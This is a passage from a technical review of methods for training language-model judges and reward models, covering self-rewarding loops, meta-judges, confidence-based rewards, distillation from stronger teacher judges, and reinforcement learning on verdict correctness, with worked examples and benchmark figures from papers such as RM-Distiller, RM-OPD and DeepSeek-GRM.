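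Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of reasoning tasks among their prompts, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge each step of a solution and learn from pairs of steps. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but they ran only three rounds in one setting, leaving later experiments to test whether the judging keeps improving.

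### Judging the judgments

In the original loop, the new training pairs contain answers but no judgments, so the model isn't directly trained to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that training by giving the model a third role, as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments. The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much smaller model than the one in the original study, after fine-tuning it on that study's judging examples.

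For each prompt, the model writes 7 answers and grades each one 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, it compares the judgments in pairs, in both orders, to decide which applies the grading rules more accurately. A rating formula of the Bradley-Terry form turns the wins and losses into a score for each judgment. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgments become a DPO pair, used alongside the usual pairs of answers. To keep answers from growing longer, the method chooses the shortest of the answers with near-top scores and rejects the longest of those near the bottom.

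With the meta-judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. The ordinary self-rewarding loop, with the same length control, reached 35.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, and their confidence intervals overlap.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker:

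| Judge's agreement | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With human rankings | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| With GPT-4, on fixed pairs | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 57.4% |

Agreement with people peaked in the second round and then returned to its starting level. The paper attributes this to the model's own answers drifting away from the human-written answers in the test. On the fixed pairs, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 more often than the ordinary loop's judge did (57.4% against 53.0%), but with only 170 pairs, that is a difference of about eight. In another test, each judge picked what it considered the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. The final judges were practically equal on this test, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

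The meta-judge also developed a strong bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate a good answer from a better one. The last two rounds trained the model only on answers, and the paper lists the meta-judge's remaining biases among the obstacles to further progress. The meta-judge had the same problem as the judge, because nothing outside the model showed which of two judgments was right.

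### Labels from constructed answers

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) builds its training pairs so that nobody has to judge which answer is better. A language model first answers an instruction normally. It then writes a similar but different instruction and a good answer to that one. If the original question is how to freeze bread, the second answer might explain very well how to freeze bread dough. It reads fluently but answers the wrong question, so the first answer is very probably better.

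The judge in training then writes 15 judgments of each pair. The method keeps one judgment with the correct verdict, chosen at random, and drops the pair if there is none. Fine-tuning on the kept judgments produces the next judge, which repeats the process on the same kind of pairs. Each round of training restarts from the original weights, so only the judgments carry over. Wang and colleagues expect the training set to grow as the judge improves, because it will get more of the hard pairs right.

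They applied this to Llama 3 70B Instruct, using 20,582 reasoning prompts from real conversations. The model's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 in the first round and reached 88.3 in the fifth. The same procedure with human preference labels peaked at 87.0. The largest gain was on hard chat, from 58.9 to 84.2. The reasoning score rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, although all the training prompts were reasoning prompts.

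On MT-Bench, however, agreement with human judgments hardly changed, rising from 77.8% to 78.9% with a dip to 77.5% in the fourth round. Constructed pairs may mainly teach a judge to notice when a polished answer misses the question, which would help much more on some tests than on others. Constructing the pairs by simply asking a model for a bad answer gave a RewardBench score of 80.7, about three points lower than the modified-instruction method after comparable training.

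The name "self-taught" is only partly accurate. Mistral's Mixtral model wrote both answers in every pair, as well as the judgments for the first round. Copying Mixtral's correct judgments in that round produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained on RewardBench, or about two-thirds of the improvement. The later rounds, which used Llama's own judgments, added the other 4.4 points. Wang and colleagues measured only how accurately the trained model judges answers, and did not use it to train a policy.

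### Rewards from confidence and majority answers

Other methods compute a reward without having the model write a verdict. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two families. In the first, a solution gets a higher reward when the model was more confident while writing it. One version uses the average log-probability of the solution's tokens. Another uses the negative average entropy of the next-token probabilities, so the reward is highest when the model is almost certain of each next token.

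The second family of methods rewards agreement among a model's own answers. The model solves a problem several times, and the solutions that reach the most common final answer earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. If five of eight solutions give 12 and three give 15, the five earn the reward even if the correct answer is 15. Unlike a log-probability, a majority vote counts all phrasings of an answer together. But it requires final answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

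Both families assume that confidence or agreement correlates with correctness. In experiments by He and colleagues, performance under these rewards first rose and then collapsed, and when it collapsed depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, so the researchers recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a particular set of test questions.

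In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank a model's confidence and self-agreement as the least reliable signals for self-improvement, below learned judges, software tests and formal proof checkers. They describe this ranking as a qualitative pattern in the literature. Their reason is that a judge with the same weights as the model shares its errors, so the self-improvement loop can most strongly reward the mistakes the model is surest of.

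### What sharpening does to the probabilities

The most developed theoretical defence of the loop is by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They replace the written verdict with a simpler reward, the log-probability that the current model gives to an answer. Each round maximizes this reward with the usual KL penalty, measured from the current model, so the best policy for the next round is

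π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(log π_t(y|x) / β) = π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. With β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 |

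Answer A ends up most likely because it started out most likely, whether or not it is correct. If B is the correct answer, three rounds cut the model's chance of giving it from 30% to 2%.

Sharpening can still raise a model's average score. If A is correct on 70% of prompts and B on the other 30%, with the same starting probabilities each time, the model's accuracy rises from 44% to 53% after one round and 64% after two. It approaches 70%, the share of prompts on which the model's most likely answer is right, while getting steadily worse on the rest. Training without access to the correct answers can therefore produce real gains on a benchmark, but only up to that limit. If the most likely answer were right on only 30% of prompts, the same training would lower accuracy from 36% towards 30%.

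A written verdict can overturn the model's first preference, which the log-probability reward can't do. Suppose the judge gives B a 4 and the other two answers a 3. With β = 1, the new probabilities are 0.33 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.13 for C, so B becomes the most likely answer after one round. The loop of Yuan and colleagues can therefore correct a common error if the model scores the right answer higher when judging, but it can also replace a correct favourite with a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues' theory covers neither case, because its judge's rewards always agree with the model's own tendencies.

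### Why more than one round can help

Li and colleagues found that a policy fully optimized for its own endogenous reward gains nothing from a second round. The KL penalty explains why the table above shows a different result. A fully optimized policy already puts all its probability on its favourite answer, so a second round can't raise that probability further. With β = 1, the first round raises A's probability only to 0.66. The next round computes its reward from the new probabilities, in which A's lead over B has grown from 0.51 to 1.02 in log-probability, so it raises A's probability again.

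If training were exact, a single round could achieve the same result as these repeated rounds. Two rounds with β = 1 raise each probability to the fourth power, as does one round with β = 1/3. Several rounds can help in practice because training uses a limited number of samples. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. If one round of training raises its probability to 1%, the chance of seeing it in the next 100 samples is 63%. Repeated rounds can therefore find an answer that a single batch would probably miss.

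Only the second reason matters in Fu and colleagues' main theorem, which assumes a light penalty, with β no larger than about 1/√n for *n* training pairs. For 10,000 pairs, ignoring constants, β would be at most about 0.01, the value in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment. At that value, one exact round would make most favourites nearly certain, so later rounds would have much left to do only if sampling error had made the first round inexact.

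### What the theory guarantees

Fu and colleagues measure how ready a model is for this process with the policy condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

A model that always gives its most likely answer has κ = 1. In the single-prompt example, κ starts at 2 and falls to 1.5, 1.2 and 1.02. For long answers, κ can be very large. If the most likely token never has a probability above 0.9, no 100-token answer can have a probability above about 0.003%, so κ is at least about 38,000.

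Their first result is a lower bound on how badly a single round can fail. They count a prompt as a failure when the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 50% or less. Above 50%, choosing the likeliest token at each step always reproduces the favourite, whereas below it this can go wrong. For some problems, any method that uses *n* samples in a single round must fail on a share of prompts of at least roughly

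√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. A hesitant starting model therefore needs a great many samples.

The second result is an upper limit for *T* rounds with *n* pairs in each. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

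(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here *c* is the lowest probability that any favourite answer has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its nearest rival. Because of the factor 1/√n, quadrupling the number of pairs halves the limit if the other quantities stay the same. The starting model appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If nc = 9, for example, each extra round halves it. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start that would make a single round fail.

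The formula contains no term for truth or human preferences. The paper calls *y** the "optimal response", but defines it as the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model grows more confident in that answer, even if it is false. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not target an external preference. They expect consistency to prepare the model for effective learning, but the later rounds use the same reward.

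The claim about a poor start is also weaker than it looks. The definition of *c* covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The last term in the brackets is therefore no larger than the first, and removing it can at most halve the limit. Defining *c* over the later rounds alone would avoid this, but the theorem would then have to assume that the model is reasonably confident after the first round, which is much of what the repeated rounds are supposed to achieve.

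The limit is of little use for answers of realistic length. In the 100-token example, *c* is at most 0.003%. If each favourite is about 10% more likely than its nearest rival and δ is 0.5, the limit, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, falls below 100% only with more than 15 million pairs per round, compared with the 3,964 that Yuan and colleagues used in their first round.

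## The view that a stronger model's judgments should be copied

Training a model on its own judgments mostly sharpens preferences it already has. A stronger model can draw distinctions that a weaker one misses, so many developers train a smaller judge to copy the stronger model's judgments. The smaller judge needs little enough compute to grade every answer in a training run. Developers copy anything from a single letter marking the better answer in each pair to the probability of every token in a written critique.

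The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without human labels of harm, though people still provided the labels for helpfulness. They showed a language model, the teacher, a conversation, two answers and a written principle, and asked which answer fitted the principle better, A or B. They then trained a separate reward model, also called a preference model, to match the probabilities the teacher gave the two letters. If the teacher gave A 80%, the reward model learned to do the same, which under Bradley-Terry means scoring A about 1.4 higher than B. When the teacher reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to a narrow band around 50%.

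### Copying only the labels

Later developers often copied only a stronger model's choice between two answers. *RM-Distiller* describes this as the standard practice, in which the student model learns from these choices as if people had made them. This works with any stronger model that can answer a question, including one available only through a paid interface.

A label that records only which response the teacher preferred discards the teacher's confidence. Training the student to match a teacher's 80% confidence in response A penalizes a gap wider than 1.4 between the student's scores for the two responses, but training on the label "A" always favours a wider gap, whether the teacher was 51% sure or 99%. The student is therefore trained the same way on a pair where one response is trivially better as on a pair where one response contains a dangerous error.

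The label also doesn't identify which difference between the answers mattered. Two answers from different models usually differ in length, layout and tone as well as in quality, and the student can learn to judge by any of these. As a baseline, *RM-Distiller* trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on GPT-4o's labels for pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions. On RM-Bench, the student was right on 91.9% of the easy pairs, where the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and on 13.6% of the hard pairs, where the worse answer has it. A judge that looked only at style would score 100% and 0%. GPT-4o scored 83.8% and 48.2%, and the untrained student, prompted as a judge, scored 69.6% and 34.3%. Copying the labels therefore made the student rely more on style than it had before training, and more than GPT-4o did.

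### Adding the teacher's other abilities

In *RM-Distiller*, the student still outputs a single number, but the teacher provides more than a label. The teacher first writes its own answer, compares it with the rejected one, and explains what is wrong with the rejected answer. It then edits the rejected answer as little as possible to fix the error. In the paper's example, an answer tells the user to get the last element of a Python list with `L[0]`, and the corrected version changes only the index, to `L[-1]`. The two versions have the same length and style, so the student can tell them apart only by the error.

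The teacher also scores both versions. The student then learns to reproduce the gap between the scores, using the loss

[(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)) − (s(x, y_chosen) − s(x, y_rejected))]²

where *r* is the student's score and *s* the teacher's. If the teacher gives 7 and 4, the loss is zero when the student's scores differ by 3. Pairs with a very small gap or almost no edit drop out of the training set.

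In the last component, the student keeps the layer that predicts text and continues to learn from the teacher's answers, so that learning to score doesn't weaken its knowledge of language. If the teacher is open and has the same vocabulary, the student also learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. When the teacher is GPT-4o, the student learns only from its text.

The researchers added the components one at a time, with these average scores:

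| Training | RewardBench, GPT-4o as teacher | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B as teacher | RM-Bench, GPT-4o as teacher | RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.3 | 71.8 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| With score gaps | 72.7 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| With edited answers | 76.8 | 78.7 | 58.8 | 61.5 |
| With the teacher's writing | 79.5 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |

Of the added components, only the score gaps copy more of the teacher's judgment, and with GPT-4o as teacher they account for 2.4 of the 9.2 points gained on RewardBench. The rest came from better pairs and the teacher's writing. The components were added in a fixed order, so the table can't show what each would do alone. The added components help most when data is scarce. With only 1,000 instructions and GPT-4o as teacher, the student trained only on labels scored 50.3 on RewardBench, and the student trained with the full method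 scored 76.1.

The method requires several calls to the teacher for each pair and recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the full method raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's student from 13.6% to 32.2%, still well below chance and slightly below the untrained model.

### Copying the score distribution

A teacher that reasons before it grades can be accurate but slow. Jin and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to reproduce the result of the reasoning and can do without the steps. Their student in *Z-Reward*, which grades generated images, minimizes

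KL(q_T(s | image, reasoning) ‖ q_S(s | image))

where q_T and q_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each grade *s*. The teacher comes first in this divergence, so the student pays heavily for giving a low probability to any grade that the teacher considers likely.

Only the teacher's context includes the reasoning, so the student's loss is lowest when it predicts the teacher's grade distribution averaged over all the reasoning the teacher might write. Suppose the teacher's reasoning leads to a confident 4 on 60% of runs and a confident 5 on the other 40%. A single run of the teacher yields either 4 or 5, while the student learns to predict both grades in those proportions, which gives an expected score of 4.4. Copying the distribution can thus restore the uncertainty that is lost when a judge reasons its way to a single grade.

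The student reached 88.6% agreement with human preferences using one output token per grade, while judges of the same size that wrote out their reasoning used about 750. A model of the student's size reached 74.6% when it learned directly from human grades, and about 84% when it learned to reason and grade by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The student therefore learned something from the larger model that a model of its size didn't learn from the same human grades. But the teacher had learned from human annotators, who graded images in half-point steps against a long document of worked examples, so the student was still copying human judgment indirectly.

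Leaving out the reasoning also gives users a numerical grade without an explanation. Even the teacher's explanation isn't fully reliable, because its training supervised the grade directly. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the grade sometimes depended more on this supervision than on the reasoning written before it.

### Compressing the reasoning

A judge can also keep the intermediate steps without writing them in words. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) built LatentGRM, a judge that compares two answers using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular request. An ordinary rubric-based judge writes an assessment of each answer on each criterion. This took 580 to 720 tokens on average in their tests, while LatentGRM takes 64 to 79 steps.

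A language model normally chooses one token at each step and reads it back in as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. LatentGRM reads back a weighted average of several tokens' embeddings:

z = Σ α_v · E(v)

where E(v) is the embedding of token *v*, and the weights α_v add up to 1. If the model is at 70% for "met" and 30% for "partial", the next step starts from a vector that contains both possibilities. An ordinary judge would have had to pick one.

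In the first of two training stages, an encoder reads a written assessment up to some point and compresses that part into these averages, about one for every eight tokens. A decoder must then recover the rest of the assessment and the verdict from them. The cuts fall at the ends of sentences or criteria where possible, which raised average accuracy across four tests by 1.8 points over cutting at fixed intervals. In the second stage, the judge sees only the request, the rubric and the two answers, and learns to produce the compressed sequence itself before giving its verdict. The 35,612 training examples came from a collection whose makers kept only rubrics that led to the recorded preference, so the reasoning had already passed a check against outside labels.

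Yuan, Liang and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a judge that learned to write the same assessments in full, using the same 8-billion-parameter model. With five votes per comparison, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight tests and the writing judge 68.1%. This lead comes entirely from one test, RewardBench 2's Focus, which measures whether a judge prefers answers that stay on topic. Without it, both judges average 66.3%. LatentGRM was 6.1 to 7.0 times faster in the setup developers would normally use. On eight processors, it judged 716 chat comparisons in 88 seconds, while the writing judge took 540.

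The judge's decision depends in good part on the compressed steps, not on the prompt alone. The researchers tested this on 398 pairs by changing one criterion so that it favoured a particular answer, then giving the judge the original rubric together with the compressed steps it had produced under the changed one. On average, the log-odds of the favoured answer rose by 2.75, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 94%. When they also changed the visible rubric, the log-odds rose by 4.58.

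Those steps are harder to read. A separate model translated compressed sequences back into text and recovered every criterion's assessment in 94% of cases, compared with 19% for a version that saw only the prompt. However, these sequences came from the encoder, which had read the teacher's written assessment, so the result doesn't establish that translations of the sequences the judge produces on its own would be equally faithful.

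### Copying the teacher's token probabilities

The most complete copying so far includes the probability of each token in the judge's reasoning. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) use on-policy distillation to train one student from three specialist teachers, aiming for a single judge for mathematics, code and safety. To make their case, they first show what happens when one model learns all three by ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as they added subjects to its training data.

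| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.89 | 86.58 | 86.79 |
| Mathematics | 68.92 | 96.42 | 91.57 |
| Mathematics and code | 67.97 | 93.96 | 93.39 |
| All three | 82.16 | 92.62 | 93.80 |

Mathematics training lowered safety accuracy by 3 points, and adding the other subjects cost mathematics almost 4. Su and colleagues explain this by conflicting updates. Let g_d be the gradient for subject *d*, the direction in which changing the weights raises that subject's loss fastest. After one training step of size η, the loss for subject *e* changes by about

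−η · [λ_e‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d⟨g_e, g_d⟩]

where the sum runs over the other subjects and the λs are their weights in training. If safety's gradient is (1, 0), mathematics' is (−2, 1) and both have weight ½, the bracket equals ½ − 1 = −½. The safety loss then rises, although safety is half of the training and the combined loss falls.

They also object that the reward is too coarse. The judge receives 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and this reward applies to every token in its critique, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a sound argument that reaches the same verdict.

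RM-OPD therefore separates learning the skills from combining them:

1. Three copies of one base model learn to judge mathematics, code and safety by reinforcement learning, each from about 25,000 labelled pairs.
2. The student, a fourth copy of the same base model, reads a pair and writes eight critiques, each ending in a verdict.
3. The specialist for that subject reads each critique and computes the probability it would have given to every token the student wrote.
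4. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities becomes the training signal for that token.

For the token j_t at position *t*, the signal is

a_t = clip(log q(j_t) − log p(j_t), −10, 10)

where *q* is the specialist's probability and *p* the student's, each given the critique so far. Clipping replaces anything beyond ±10 with the limit, which happens only if one model finds the token over 22,000 times as likely as the other does.

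Suppose the student is checking an algebra solution and writes "Factoring is correct", and treat each word as a token:

| Token | Student's probability | Specialist's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| correct | 0.70 | 0.07 | −2.30 |

Training makes the student more likely to mention the factoring, leaves the probability of "is" unchanged and lowers the probability of "correct". The specialist doesn't have to write its own critique, and this stage uses no labels. On average the signal lowers the reverse KL at each position, but it treats the preceding text as fixed, so the student gets no credit for a token that only leads to better tokens later.

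Su and colleagues adjust this signal in two ways. First, they reweight it to give each subject a third of the influence. Critiques of mathematics are long and made up 63% of the student's tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety, so an average over tokens would mostly teach mathematics. At those proportions, a mathematics token gets a weight of about 0.5 and a safety token about 2.3. Second, they give each specialist a checklist that the student doesn't see, so the student has to learn the criteria through the probabilities. The mathematics checklist, for instance, requires the specialist to solve the problem before comparing the answers. The checklists raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but they also lengthened the average critique from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, so the judge needs about a quarter more compute to run.

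### What the combined judge gained

Su and colleagues tested two base models on 16 sets of pairs from eight benchmarks. "Specialists" means each set went to the specialist for its subject.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.31 | 63.08 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 71.45 | 72.72 |
| RM-OPD | 75.41 | 76.06 |
| Specialists | 77.41 | 75.11 |

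RM-OPD beats mixed training by 3.96 and 3.34 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 4.60 to 5.55%. Both methods used the same starting model and data, but RM-OPD needed four training runs and the mixed judge needed only one. The average gives equal weight to tests of very different sizes. More than a third of the gain on Qwen comes from JudgeBench, which supplies 163 of the 35,184 test cases.

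The evidence that interference is the cause is also less clear than the table of trade-offs suggests. In a further experiment, the DeepSeek model was trained with the mixed method on mathematics alone, so no other subject could interfere. In principle this is the same training that produced the mathematics specialist, yet the resulting judge averaged 83.87% on four mathematics tests, while the specialist averaged 86.91%. Other details of training can evidently produce a difference of 3 points. The trend as subjects were added is better evidence of interference. The mixed judge's mathematics score rose from 83.87% to 84.71% when code was added, then fell to 81.76% when safety was added. At the same steps, RM-OPD's score rose from 84.10% to 86.99%, then fell to 86.02%.

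The evidence for the reweighting has a similar weakness. Removing the reweighting lowered accuracy by 3.43 points on code and 2.48 on safety, but about 70% of the drop on code comes from JudgeBench's 73 code pairs, where the versions with and without it differ by seven pairs.

Results were mixed on tasks outside the three subjects. On ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench, RM-OPD scored 60.98%, the base model 59.43% and the mixed judge 58.14%. When the judge had to prefer the best answer to each of several alternatives, RM-OPD beat the mixed judge by 5.30 points on creative writing and 6.75 on professional writing. But on plain pairs of creative writing, RM-OPD scored 64.96% and the mixed judge 67.72%. None of the specialists had learned to judge fiction, so the student had no relevant skill to copy.

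The critiques are not always sound either. In one of the paper's showcase examples, a function should return the product of a number's odd digits, or 0 if there are none. The faulty version returns 0 whenever the product is 1. The mixed judge preferred it for being shorter. RM-OPD's judge, which was trained with supervision on every token, traced the function on the number 1, found the bug and chose correctly. But its reasoning also claimed that the function handles 11 properly, when the same bug makes it return 0.

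### Whether more copying is better

Copying more of a teacher's output doesn't always help. Jin and colleagues compared two students of the same size, trained with the same teacher to judge images. The one trained by on-policy distillation, which copies the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own text, reached 83.1% agreement with human preferences. That was 5.5 points below the student that copied only the distribution of grades, and slightly below the small model that had learned to reason without a teacher. They argue that the teacher gives probabilities only for what the student writes, so if the student never checks for the flaw that decides the grade, those probabilities can't teach it to.

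The student in *Z-Reward* was a third of its teacher's size, while each student in *RM-OPD* was a copy of the model its specialists were trained from. A student with the same abilities as the specialist is more likely to write some critiques that the specialist would rate highly, which training can then reinforce. The tasks also differ. Checking a proof may require writing out the steps, whereas a model may be able to grade an image's realism without doing so. These differences could explain why the two results differ, but neither study varied them one at a time. *RM-OPD* compares its method with mixed reinforcement learning and other developers' judges, so it doesn't show whether copying the specialists' verdict probabilities alone would have worked as well with far less computation.

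In practice, how a developer can copy a teacher's judgments often depends on access to the teacher. On-policy distillation as Su and colleagues run it requires the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. A developer who can reach the strongest available judge only through an interface that returns text can copy only its labels, scores and edited answers. The developer may then have to choose between learning from a weaker teacher's token probabilities and learning from a stronger teacher's text. All of RM-OPD's models had 7 billion parameters.

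### How a student can surpass its teacher

Su and colleagues report that their student sometimes beats its specialists, which they call an emergent effect. On the DeepSeek model, the student's overall lead of about one point comes from safety. Across twelve of the tests, it beat the safety specialist by 2.2 points but trailed the specialists in mathematics by 0.9 and in code by 0.2. On Qwen, the student was 2 points behind overall. On one safety test it scored 73.85%, below both the specialist (78.95%) and the untrained model (78.38%). Because the effect changes direction with the base model, these results are weak evidence that it is a general property of the method.

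Still, a copy can beat its original, for example by averaging out random mistakes. *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with models that answer questions rather than judge answers. The teacher answered each question many times, and an answer became the label only if it made up more than 70% of the attempts. A reward model trained on these labels then guided the student's reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter student reached 83.02% on grade-school mathematics, while its 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 80.97% in a single attempt. No student came close to the 70-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 93.18%.

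If a teacher is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent across attempts, the majority of five attempts is right 94% of the time. A student trained on these majority votes can therefore outscore the teacher on a benchmark that uses the teacher's single attempts. But voting removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so the student still learns any mistake the teacher makes consistently.

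Students may also outscore their teacher because an outside source has removed the teacher's mistakes. In *RM-Distiller*, students that learned from the teacher alone scored 79.5 and 80.2 on RewardBench, below their teachers GPT-4o (82.4) and Qwen3-14B (83.9). A second experiment used reliable preference labels and dropped every pair on which the teacher disagreed with them. Those students scored 83.6 and 84.5, slightly above their teachers, because the labels had corrected the teachers' mistakes. The students also passed both teachers on IFBench, which tests whether a judge notices unmet instructions, with 57.9 against GPT-4o's 50.8. This may be because the students had trained on thousands of answers that differed by one fault, while the teachers had only a prompt.

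A higher total also doesn't show which errors the student makes. Suppose a teacher judges 750 of 1,000 pairs correctly and its student 770. The student might have corrected 150 of the teacher's 250 errors and made 130 new ones. Or it might have corrected 50, made 30 new ones and repeated the other 200, which is 80% of the teacher's errors. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two judges pair by pair, which the benchmark averages in these studies don't do.

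In on-policy distillation, the training signal alone doesn't show whether the teacher is right. If a specialist teacher gives "correct" a probability of 95% after a false step in a proof, and the student gives it 50%, the signal is +0.64 and training moves the student towards the mistake. Su and colleagues list this among their method's limitations.

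## The view that a judge must be trained on evidence from outside the model

A judge trained only by imitation can't learn that its source is wrong, whether it copies a model's log-probabilities, its own earlier verdicts or a teacher's critiques. On the fourth view, some of the training signal must therefore come from evidence that no model in the loop produced, such as a person's preference label, a math answer that a program can check, or an expert's written comments.

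If a teacher model wrongly prefers the longer answer on 15 of every 100 pairs, a student that copies it perfectly makes the same 15 mistakes. If careful readers label the pairs, their labels will contradict the student on those 15, which makes them the most useful pairs for training it. Reliable labels also let *RM-Distiller*'s students slightly outscore their teachers.

### Rewarding the right verdict

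Supervised fine-tuning on labels teaches a judge to give the right verdict but not how to reason about it, and fine-tuning on explanations requires someone to write them. In reinforcement learning on verdict correctness, the judge writes its own reasoning before giving a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches the known label. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely.

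DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, two judges from 2025, both learned this way through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several judgments of the same answers and compares their rewards. Each judgment gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct verdict gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets −1, and three of four sampled judgments are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct judgment an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one an advantage of −1.73. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct judgments and lowers it for every token in the wrong one. If all four verdicts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

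### DeepSeek-GRM

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a judge that writes its own principles, or weighted criteria, for each request. It then writes a critique and scores each answer from 1 to 10. When a user asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies, for instance, the judge gave the depth of the analogies 30% of the weight.

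An early test suggested that the principles needed outside labels. Gemma 2 27B, the open Google model the researchers built the judge on, scored 59.1% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs without principles and 64.0% with its own. It scored 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep those that had led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o did not improve with its own unfiltered principles but rose from 76.1% to 77.8% with the filtered ones. These figures overstate the benefit of the filtered principles, because the filter used the labels of the test pairs.

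DeepSeek-V2.5 first wrote three judgments for each set of answers. The researchers discarded the wrong judgments, along with any set that DeepSeek judged correctly all three times, and trained Gemma on the rest by supervised fine-tuning. They then trained Gemma with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if its highest score went to the best answer and −1 otherwise. The KL penalty had to be fairly strong, because with a weak one the judge tended to fail on whole categories, such as ordinary chat.

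The researchers also left out each stage in turn. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtered judgments | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| With filtered judgments | 68.8% | 69.9% |

Either stage alone adds about 2.7 points, and the two together add 3.8. Both stages used the labels, the first to filter judgments and the second to reward them, so the table compares two ways of using outside evidence. It doesn't show how well a judge would do by copying DeepSeek-V2.5 without any labels. Some of the labels were also not independent of language models. They came from UltraFeedback, a collection built from AI feedback, and the researchers had to relabel part of it because of its quality.

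The judge can also sample several judgments and add up the scores. In one of the paper's examples, two programs compute a number sequence, and one of them wrongly adds an extra term. The first judgment treated both programs as faulty and gave each an 8. The next two found the real error and gave the correct program 9 and 10, and the faulty one 5 and 7. The correct program won 27 to 20 despite the bad first judgment.

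The judge's average accuracy was 67.9% with one sampled judgment and 71.0% with 32. When it always chose the most likely next token, a single judgment reached 69.9%, only 1.1 points lower than 32 sampled ones. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model on the known labels to predict which judgments were correct. Counting only the half of the judgments that this model rated highest raised accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o.

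DeepSeek-GRM did poorly on questions with checkable answers. It picked the correct one of two answers 59.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a conventional reward model trained from the same base model.

### RM-R1

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) emphasize more where the reasoning comes from. Their judge first classifies the request. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself before comparing the two answers. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and explains the weights.

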